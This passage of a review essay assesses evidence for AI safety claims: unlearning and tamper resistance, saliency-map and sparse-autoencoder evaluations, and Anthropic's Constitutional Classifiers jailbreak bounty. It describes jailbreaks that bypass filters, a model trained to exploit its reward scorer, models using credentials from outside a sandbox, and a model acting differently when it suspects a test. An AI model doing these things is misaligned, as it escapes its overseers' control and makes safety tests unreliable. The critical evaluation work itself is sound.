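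The main claim for RMU was about attackers who can use the model only through a company's service. Fine-tuning an open copy doesn't refute that claim, and Li and colleagues had themselves reported that RMU was vulnerable to it. Readers who took RMU to be a safeguard for open-weight models were assuming a broader threat model than the paper's. Even the narrow claim is somewhat too strong, since Deeb and Roger cite later work in which people recovered the knowledge with handwritten jailbreaks.

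The further claim that the method did more than hide information was wrong whatever the threat model, because whether knowledge remains in the weights doesn't depend on who is attacking the model.

Qi and colleagues recommend stating claims the way makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't imply that nobody can open the safe, and buyers can decide whether 15 minutes is enough.

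### Leaving the knowledge out

If knowledge is so hard to remove, a developer could avoid teaching it in the first place. Deeb and Roger considered this impractical because it means filtering an enormous collection of text and retraining the model from scratch. Li and colleagues objected instead that users could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested data filtering as a defense against retraining, using models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on data from which text related to biological threats had been removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. Filtering outperformed safeguards added after training, such as Circuit Breakers, by more than a factor of ten, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The main stated limit is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied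 in the prompt or found with a search tool, so filtering needs other safeguards alongside it.

This claim is more plausible than TAR's because a model that never learned something has nothing to uncover, so an attacker has to teach it, which takes more data and computing power. But *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 steps cost only about $200. Larger models cost more per step, but they might also learn in fewer steps, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how resistance changes with size.

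### Attackers who don't need to retrain

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning against well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Attack success rates rose from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent, depending on the case. This result reverses earlier claims by widening the threat model, but the added attacker is weaker than the one the developers had planned for. Tamirisa and colleagues had explicitly left jailbreaks out of TAR's threat model. That was a reasonable way to study one problem at a time, but a real attacker would try the easy methods first.

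*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same criticism of the field's focus on fine-tuning, arguing that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal states with far fewer resources. One of its three test models had safety built in from the start of training, so the criticism isn't limited to safeguards added at the end of training.

*TamperTest*, a 2026 framework for testing fine-tuning attacks, measures a model's safety and abilities throughout an attack instead of only before and after. An attacker can stop at whatever point gives the most useful harmful model, and a test run only at the end could miss that point.

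RMU is still a baseline for new methods. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reported an unlearning method with lower accuracy than RMU on WMDP's biology and computer security questions and slightly higher accuracy on MMLU. But RMU had already brought the biology score close to chance while leaving most of the knowledge in the model, so a lower score on the same questions can't show that the newer method removes more.

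## Do newer interpretability methods beat simpler ones?

Interpretability methods are tools for finding out how a model arrives at its outputs. Researchers hope to use them to catch problems that ordinary tests miss, such as a hidden goal or a reliance on misleading clues. Papers introducing new methods claim improvements, as papers on defenses do, but these claims are harder to check. People rarely try to defeat an interpretability method, so its weaknesses can go unnoticed for years.

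A few researchers have looked for worst cases. A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly performs one task by itself, and researchers normally check that it matches the full network on average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) instead searched a million combinations of inputs for those where three published circuits differed most from their full networks. On ordinary inputs, two of the circuits sometimes gave very different answers from the full networks. One of these two identifies who receives an object in sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to", and many of its worst failures involved romantic objects.

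The other difficulty is that there is no agreed right answer. A photograph of a cat has a correct label, but nobody knows which pixels the network used to choose its label. Comparing a method's answer with a human expert's doesn't solve this. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) showed why in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, using a network that reads chest X-rays. They retrained it in two ways, then used the same method each time to map the pixels it relied on. For one lung condition, the map's hit rate on the area that radiologists had marked rose from 11 to 58 percent with one kind of training and fell to 3 percent with the other. The network diagnosed the condition about equally well throughout. A low hit rate may therefore mean that the network relies on other parts of the image, not that the method is faulty.

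Researchers have to rely on controls instead. They apply the method to something it should not be able to explain, such as a network with random weights, or compare its answers with random guesses. If the control scores as well as the real test, the method's score is little evidence that it works.

### Two tests for saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision. In the simplest version, a pixel's importance is the gradient of the chosen label's score with respect to that pixel. These maps look noisy. Later methods produce cleaner maps, which are easy to mistake for better explanations. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values at certain steps of the gradient calculation. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the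 photograph.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, working back from the last layer to the first, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which draws coarse maps from one of the network's last layers, changed as they should. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the network.

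After the team randomised many of the model's layers, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but it no longer matched the original map on which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) instead tested whether the maps identify the pixels that carry information. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), blanks out the pixels that a map ranks highest in every image, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A better map should make accuracy fall further. Retraining takes a lot of computation, but without it a classifier may fail on blanked images only because it has never seen any. When the team blanked 90 percent of pixels at random, an existing classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent, while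 a retrained one reached 63.5 percent.

The test used three image collections, with five networks trained for each setting. The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than picking pixels at random. So did SmoothGrad, which averages 15 maps per image and was often worse than a single map. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

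| Method | Does the map depend on the network? (Adebayo and colleagues) | Does it find informative pixels? (Hooker and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | No better than random |
| Guided Backpropagation | No | No better than random |
| Integrated Gradients | Partly | No better than random |
| SmoothGrad | Yes | No better than random |
| GradCAM | Yes | Not tested |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad | Not in the main results | Much better than random |

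The plain gradient passes one test and fails the other. These results are compatible because a map can depend on the network and still highlight the wrong pixels. But both results counted against switching to Guided Backpropagation for its cleaner pictures.

### Objections to the tests

The controls had problems of their own. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the choice of images can make a sound method fail the first test. If an image contains only a handwritten digit on a blank background, any reasonable map will highlight the digit, whether or not the network has learned anything. They designed tasks to avoid this problem, including one in which each image combined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then produced clearly different maps for trained and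 random networks, and for the trained network it highlighted the correct picture. The evidence consists mostly of example images, but it is enough to refute the strong claim that Guided Backpropagation's maps do not depend on the network.

The first test also rewards noise. Two unrelated patterns of random dots don't resemble each other, so a method that drew random dots would look extremely sensitive to the network's weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved a version of this and noted that plain gradients are noisy, which may help them pass. They also found that randomizing the upper layers can leave much of a network's behavior intact, in which case a faithful map ought to stay similar. When they covered parts of an image, Guided Backpropagation predicted the changes in the network's output much better than the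 plain gradient, reversing the earlier ranking.

ROAR has a different weakness, which is that the shape of the blanked area can carry information. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Given a good map, ROAR blanks out the object, and the retrained classifier can then infer the answer from the position of the blank. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found that this leakage affects popular methods on real images. Its alternative, ROAD, fills in the blanks so that their shape is harder to detect. ROAD also skips the retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99 percent.

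ROAD, like ROAR, can give a map a better score even when the map contains no more information about the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred existing maps and ran both tests again. The blurring didn't use the network, so it couldn't add information about it, but it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81. Some of the differences were small. Both tests seem to favour maps that mark solid patches for removal. On photographs of bird species, blanking half the pixels at random left a retrained classifier with 71 percent accuracy, while blanking one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28 percent.

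That comparison weakens the most positive result in the original ROAR paper. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Some of the large advantage of these two methods could come from the shape of what they removed. The random baseline also removed scattered pixels, so it was much easier to beat than a random rectangle would have been.

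The negative findings are more reliable than the rankings. Both groups that criticised the randomisation test accept its principle that a map can't explain what a network has learned if the map stays the same whatever the network learns. But passing such a test is only weak evidence that a method explains the network, and comparing several methods' results on it is an even weaker basis for ranking them.

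### Sparse autoencoders

Much recent interpretability work on language models uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A single number in a model's internal representation of a text often responds to several unrelated things. One popular hypothesis is that the model stores many more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of those numbers. SAEs are designed to find these directions.

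If x is the model's internal state, the SAE computes

z = ReLU( W_enc x + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list z. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of z is called a latent. The second line, the decoder, tries to rebuild x by adding up one direction per latent, each multiplied by that latent's value. Training minimises

average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖z‖₁ ]

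The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second adds up the values of all the latents, which pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose x has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x perfectly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so training favours the second, which uses a single latent. A researcher would then look at the texts that activate this latent most strongly and, if they were all about the sea, label it "the sea". A real SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, might turn 2,304 numbers into 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time.

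Researchers compare SAEs mainly on two quantities. Sparsity is the average number of active latents, written L0. Reconstruction is often measured by the explained variance:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

This is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average. A stricter measure is how much worse the language model predicts the next word when x̂ replaces x. Using more latents makes reconstruction easier, so a fair comparison holds L0 fixed.

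### Five versions and what each claimed

The original penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a concept is present. In the example above, if λ is 1 and a is the value of the third latent, training minimises (5 − a)² + a, which is smallest at a = 4.5 rather than 5. Researchers call this effect shrinkage, and much of the later work began as an attempt to remove it.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separated two decisions that the original design makes together, which latents to use and how strongly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest latents each time. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent a learned threshold θ:

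JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Their penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their values, so a latent with a value of 5 adds no more to the penalty than one with a value of 4.5. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) writes the resulting loss as ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀, where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents.

Another problem is that as an SAE grows, a narrow latent can activate in place of a broad one. For example, an "animals" latent might not activate on texts about snakes because a "snakes" latent activates instead. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses this by training several nested SAEs of increasing size, each of which must rebuild x using only its own latents. The smallest SAE has few latents, which encourages it to learn broad concepts.

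| Version | Main change | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Penalises the sum of the latents' values | The starting point |
| Gated | Chooses latents separately from their strength | Similar reconstruction with about half as many active latents |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest latents | Less harm to the language model's predictions for the same reconstruction error |
| JumpReLU | Uses a threshold for each latent and penalises their number | Better reconstruction than Gated and TopK at the same sparsity |
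| Matryoshka | Nests small SAEs inside larger ones | Broad concepts stay intact as the SAE grows |

The first three claimed gains concern how efficiently an SAE can copy the model's internal state. A more complete copy can help, because an SAE that leaves out half of the state could miss whatever the researcher is looking for. But researchers use SAEs to find concepts, so these gains matter for safety only if a better copy also makes those concepts more accurate or more useful.

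In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues tested that assumption with SAEBench, a set of eight tests applied to more than 200 SAEs. One test measures reconstruction. Others measure, for example, whether a single latent can identify a concept, whether a language model can describe what activates a latent, and whether switching off certain latents removes one kind of knowledge without harming the rest. SAEs with better reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably do better on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at keeping concepts separate, and this advantage grew as the SAEs got larger.

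The result narrows the earlier claims without refuting them. JumpReLU may well reconstruct Gemma's internal state better than TopK does, but a researcher who wants to edit concepts might still prefer a Matryoshka SAE with a worse reconstruction score. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also describes the Matryoshka design as best or nearly best at identifying and removing concepts, but adds that it doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in each training run.

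### Prompts, probes and other simple rivals

To find out whether SAEs are worth using, researchers compared them with older methods that do the same job with less compute, since comparing SAEs with one another can't show this.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compares SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks, using the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The first task, steering, is to make the model bring a chosen concept into its replies while still following instructions and writing fluently. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89 on average, while steering with an SAE latent scored about 0.17. The second task, concept detection, is to tell whether a text contains the concept. SAE latents scored about 0.70, where 1 is perfect and guessing gets 0.5. Difference-in-means scored about 0.94, and it only requires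 subtracting the model's average internal state on texts without the concept from its average state on texts with it.

The detection result depended partly on how AxBench chose latents. It normally picked each one by its written description, which could be wrong. When it used labelled examples instead, the detection score rose above 0.9, close to the simple method's, but steering did not improve.

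Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied probing, which means training a simple classifier to read a fact from a model's internal state. An ordinary linear probe uses the state directly, while an SAE probe uses the SAE's latents. The team collected 113 datasets and looked for conditions that might favour SAEs, such as few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes won on some datasets, but any method will win sometimes if it is tried often enough. The team therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a collection of standard methods improved the results when a fixed rule chose among them, and found no consistent improvement. They also got similar results to SAEs with simple methods when looking for misleading patterns in datasets, a use for which SAEs had seemed promising.

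Google DeepMind had trained and released many SAEs, so it had reason to want them to succeed. In March 2025, its interpretability team (Smith and colleagues) reported trying to detect harmful intent in users' messages. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of messages absent from their training data, including jailbreaks. A probe limited to one SAE latent couldn't even fit its training data. With about 20 latents, it did well on familiar messages but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where a safety monitor matters most. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

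These comparisons favour the simple methods in one respect, because a probe needs labelled examples of the concept, whereas an SAE learns its latents without any. When a developer already has the labels, this doesn't matter, and the simple method works better and takes less compute.

### Trained SAEs against random ones

A method can do worse than a simpler one and still have found something real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good scores show that a sparse autoencoder has found anything real, using an approach similar to the random controls for saliency maps.

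They first made artificial data with known answers. Each example mixed about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and the SAEs had 3,200 latents, one for each direction. In the more realistic version, where some directions appeared far more often than others, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. But TopK recovered 43 percent of the true directions, while JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, a variant that picks the largest latents across a whole batch of text, recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9 percent, and BatchTopK came close to only 3 of the 3,200.

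On artificial data, an older design, TopK, therefore did much better than its successors at the task SAEs exist for, and ranking the designs by reconstruction did not show this at all. The advantage may not carry over to language models. The team calls it an artifact of the simplified set-up, because on real data TopK looked no better against random baselines than the other designs.

For real models nobody knows the true directions, so the team built three baselines by preventing part of the SAE from learning:

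- In the frozen decoder, each latent keeps a random direction throughout training. The encoder can still learn when to use it.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move a little, but its cosine with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to. Training sets only the threshold and the decoder.

The table gives results, averaged over three runs, for a BatchTopK SAE with 160 active latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing here means classifying texts with a single latent, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing means changing one fact in the model's internal state, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

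| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The team also measured how easily a language model could describe the latents. One model wrote a description of each latent from texts that activated it. A second model was given 100 new texts, half of which activated the latent, and used the description to guess which ones did. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the best baseline 0.87. Latents in the partly random SAEs also had sensible descriptions, such as words for kindness or phrases about deadlines.

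Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These summary figures slightly favour the baselines because they use whichever one did best on each measure. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on both probing and causal editing. Across two language models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three runs each, the remaining comparisons don't show that the two were equal.

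The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, and in 2,304 dimensions nearly all other directions are close to right angles. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that these latents have practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a true concept, but a latent with a cosine of 0.6 could still be useful. Most of the performance survived when they raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves the decoder very little room to learn because it permits a cosine of only about 0.31 with a new direction. Causal editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

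Causal editing may be the least informative of the measures. Its score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. On the other two layers, fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53. One baseline on those layers failed to train, with zero explained variance and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485. Because these scores are so close, the test can't show that either the trained SAEs or the baseline found real concepts.

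In the study, then, trained SAEs still beat random ones, usually by a small margin. But the results refute an inference that many papers had relied on, that an SAE with high scores must have found the concepts the model uses. On probing, for example, the frozen-decoder baseline achieved almost nine-tenths of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. With 73,728 latents to choose from, one will often match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design report how far it beats all three baselines.

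### Do the same latents come back?

If an SAE has found real parts of a model, another SAE trained on the same model should find them too. Earlier studies found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different latents. According to a later study, the latents that differ between runs contribute little to reconstruction and tend to cover the same regions of the model's internal space, so two SAEs might be dividing the same regions into different latents.

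In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how this depends on the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They matched every latent to one in the reference SAE twice, once by comparing encoder vectors and once by comparing decoder vectors. A latent counted as reproduced if both methods chose the same match and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

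| Tokens | Reproduced latents, BatchTopK | Reproduced latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Two SAEs can get nearly the same scores on SAEBench while sharing one latent in fifty. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, and a single latent could identify a concept about as well as in the reference. Scores for how easily a language model could describe the latents sometimes fell as the data increased.

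Weakly matched latents could respond to different topics. In one pair with moderate similarity, the latent from the small SAE responded to words about cancer and medical research, while its partner responded to mathematics and computer code. In a closely matched pair, both latents responded to comparative words such as "larger", often followed by "than".

The older ReLU design looks more reproducible than BatchTopK here, but the comparison is unfair because the study did not match the two for sparsity. The figures for each design may also be too high. In two of the three example pairs, the partners had the same index number in both SAEs, which is extremely unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random values. SAEs with independent starting points would probably share fewer latents. On the other hand, the 0.7 threshold is strict, and Ghosh and colleagues found that the encoder and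 decoder agreed on a partner for 67 percent of BatchTopK latents even at 5 million tokens.

### How far the replies go

Defenders of SAEs have answered that critics tested them on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts but poorly suited to acting on known ones. Researchers can train a probe only for a concept they have already thought of. With an SAE, a researcher who wants to know why some headlines attract more readers could look for latents that predict readership, read their descriptions and get ideas they hadn't considered.

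This reply leaves the results on steering and probing unchallenged and adds a new claim, which needs new baselines. An obvious baseline is a language model that reads the headlines and suggests explanations. The reply is strongest when the aim is to learn about the text, because researchers can test each idea on new headlines, so it hardly matters whether the idea came from a trained latent or a random one. It is weaker when the aim is to learn about the model. SAEs that are partly random also produce latents with sensible descriptions, so a description alone doesn't show that the model uses the concept. The lack of a latent in one SAE doesn't show that the concept is absent either, because another SAE might have a latent for it.

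A second reply is that the SAEs were poorly trained or their latents poorly chosen, which has some support. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov reported in 2025 that SAE steering improved two to three times when they chose latents by how they affect the model's output instead of by which texts activate them. That would bring SAEs close to some methods that need labelled examples. But tripling the AxBench score of 0.17 gives about 0.5, far below the 0.89 for prompting the model. When the DeepMind team trained SAEs further on chat data, they closed only about half the gap between SAE probes and ordinary ones. The gains from better training support the claim that some SAEs are better than others, and Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that more data makes the latents more repeatable. But better training has not yet produced an SAE that reliably beats the simple methods at detecting or steering known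 concepts.

The reply most relevant to safety comes from auditing exercises, where investigators look for a problem without knowing what it is. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its responses, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using SAEs among other techniques, and the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed.

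The exercise supports the claim that SAEs can help with a realistic safety task, which the benchmark results had put in doubt. It doesn't show that SAEs helped more than simpler tools would have, because the successful teams could also search the model's training data. A controlled version would give every team the same access and time, but give some teams a trained SAE, others a frozen-decoder SAE, and the rest no SAE.

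## How do AI companies support claims that a new safeguard is better than the last?

Outside researchers could retest most of the techniques described so far because the code or the model was public. They can rarely retest the safeguards that companies build into their own products. The company chooses the baseline, recruits the attackers, counts the successes and decides what to publish. Anthropic has published detailed papers on two generations of one safeguard, so readers can check how well the evidence supports the claims.

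### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters added to a chatbot. One reads the user's message, and the other reads the reply as the chatbot writes it and can cut it off partway. To train the filters, developers write a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution, and a language model generates examples of each. To cover a new danger, they change the list and generate new examples.

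The filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which get a chatbot to answer nearly any question in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. Someone without expertise would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a trick that works on one question is much less useful to them.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks, nobody had got answers to all ten forbidden questions at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then built classifiers that needed less computing power, focused them on chemical weapons, and tested them on automated jailbreak attempts. The chatbot refused more than 95 percent of these attempts with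 the classifiers and 14 percent without them. The classifiers made it refuse an extra 0.38 percent of real users' requests and use 23.7 percent more computing power. A hurried reader could easily miss that this small increase in refusals was measured on a different system from the one people attacked for 3,000 hours.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a chatbot protected by Constitutional Classifiers. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, and Anthropic said one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The prototype's record was still accurate, but it was clearly poor evidence that classifiers of this kind had no universal jailbreak.

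### What changed in the second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past the older design with messages and replies that looked harmless when a filter checked each one separately. But these attacks also left the attacker with a less capable model. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2 percent to 49 percent in one case and 32.3 percent in the other.

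The team first added an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the message that prompted it. This took more computation, so they added a smaller classifier that checks all traffic and passes about 10 percent of it to the larger one. In the final system, a linear probe on the chatbot's internal state replaces the smaller classifier and requires almost no extra computation. The probe passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the system then combines its score with the larger classifier's.

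| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

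The old design in the first row is Anthropic's reimplementation of its previous system. Outsiders can't check whether it is a fair version, but it doesn't look deliberately weak. Anthropic set both it and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations, so neither could look safer just by refusing more.

The saving in computing power is the best-supported claim, because the company can measure it directly. Its size depends on the baseline. The paper's abstract reports a 40-fold reduction, but that is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing power of any system in the table. Relative to the old design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Some of the saving came from newer models and better software. Adding the second stage appeared to cut computing power by a factor of 5.4, but updating the larger classifier accounted for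 a factor of three by itself.

The claimed reduction in refusals shrinks more. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper, a reduction of almost 90 percent. But their own version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073 percent, so the reduction from that baseline is about a third. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one. These rates count every refusal, including those that stopped real attacks.

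### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

The claim about robustness rests on a less familiar measure. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. An automated judge decides this, with the risk of error that any such judge brings. The rate is

1,000 × high-risk vulnerabilities / attackers' queries

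Attackers found 13 vulnerabilities in the old design and one in the final system, but they sent the old design 3.5 times as many queries. Dividing by the number of queries corrects for this difference, and by that measure the final system is about 3.7 rather than 13 times as robust.

Anthropic counts queries only from users who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused, because some people joined the programme to use the chatbot for free. This filter is sensible, but it makes the measure depend on the classifier under test. Suppose ten attackers send 10,000 queries each and find one vulnerability between them. If a strict classifier refuses more than 5 percent of each attacker's queries, the rate is 0.01 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. If a more lenient one does so for only five attackers, including the one who found the vulnerability, the rate is 0.02, although the attackers'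 effort and success were the same.

The vulnerability counts are also small. If the old design and the final system were equally robust, the final system would still have one or none of the 14 vulnerabilities about one time in seven by chance. The evidence is stronger for the exchange classifier's basic idea, which all three newer systems share. Together, those systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they and the old design were equally robust, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. Even this calculation assumes that vulnerabilities are independent, but one skilled person may find several.

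Counting queries doesn't adjust for differences in the attackers or their task, and Anthropic changed the task partway through. For the last two systems, it stopped deducting queries from a limited credit, which probably lowered the rate by encouraging people to send more. It also gave attackers sample questions with the scoring rules, which should have made them more effective. It replaced four of the eight questions and shifted the rewards towards attacks that got more of the questions answered. The chatbot behind the classifiers also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the switch to Opus 4 mattered little because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. They may be right, but with so few vulnerabilities, even a modest effect could matter.

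They also report that the one successful attack on the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest success against any other system. This is weak evidence, because the quickest of 13 attacks will usually be quicker than a single attack.

Expert testers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The table does not include these jailbreaks.

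The paper also contains a better-controlled comparison. The team ran several classifiers, all set to the same refusal rate, on the same set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attackers. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. The team chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which is normally a fault, but equal weights did almost as well. This is good evidence that the probe catches attacks the larger classifier misses. However, because the exchanges were already recorded, the attackers could not adapt to the classifiers being tested. Attackers in the bounty programme could adapt, but that test lacked good controls.

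### When the new model suspects a test

Companies make similar claims about whole models. In November 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the only difference is that Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and computer security. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. Both claims need evidence, because a filter can block fewer requests by letting more dangerous ones through.

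Anthropic also tested whether the model would break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. The size of the improvement again depends on the baseline, since Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, had already scored 3.3 percent.

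Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Let s be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of misconduct in those scenarios, and r₀ its rate in the rest. Then

measured rate = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀

Users mostly care about how often the model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test. In the worst case, Mythos 5.2 never misbehaves when it suspects one, so this rate is its overall 3.1 percent divided by the share of scenarios in which it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspected a test in half of the scenarios, the rate would be 6.2 percent. It would have to suspect a test in about 92 percent of them for the rate to reach the 39 percent measured for Mythos 5.

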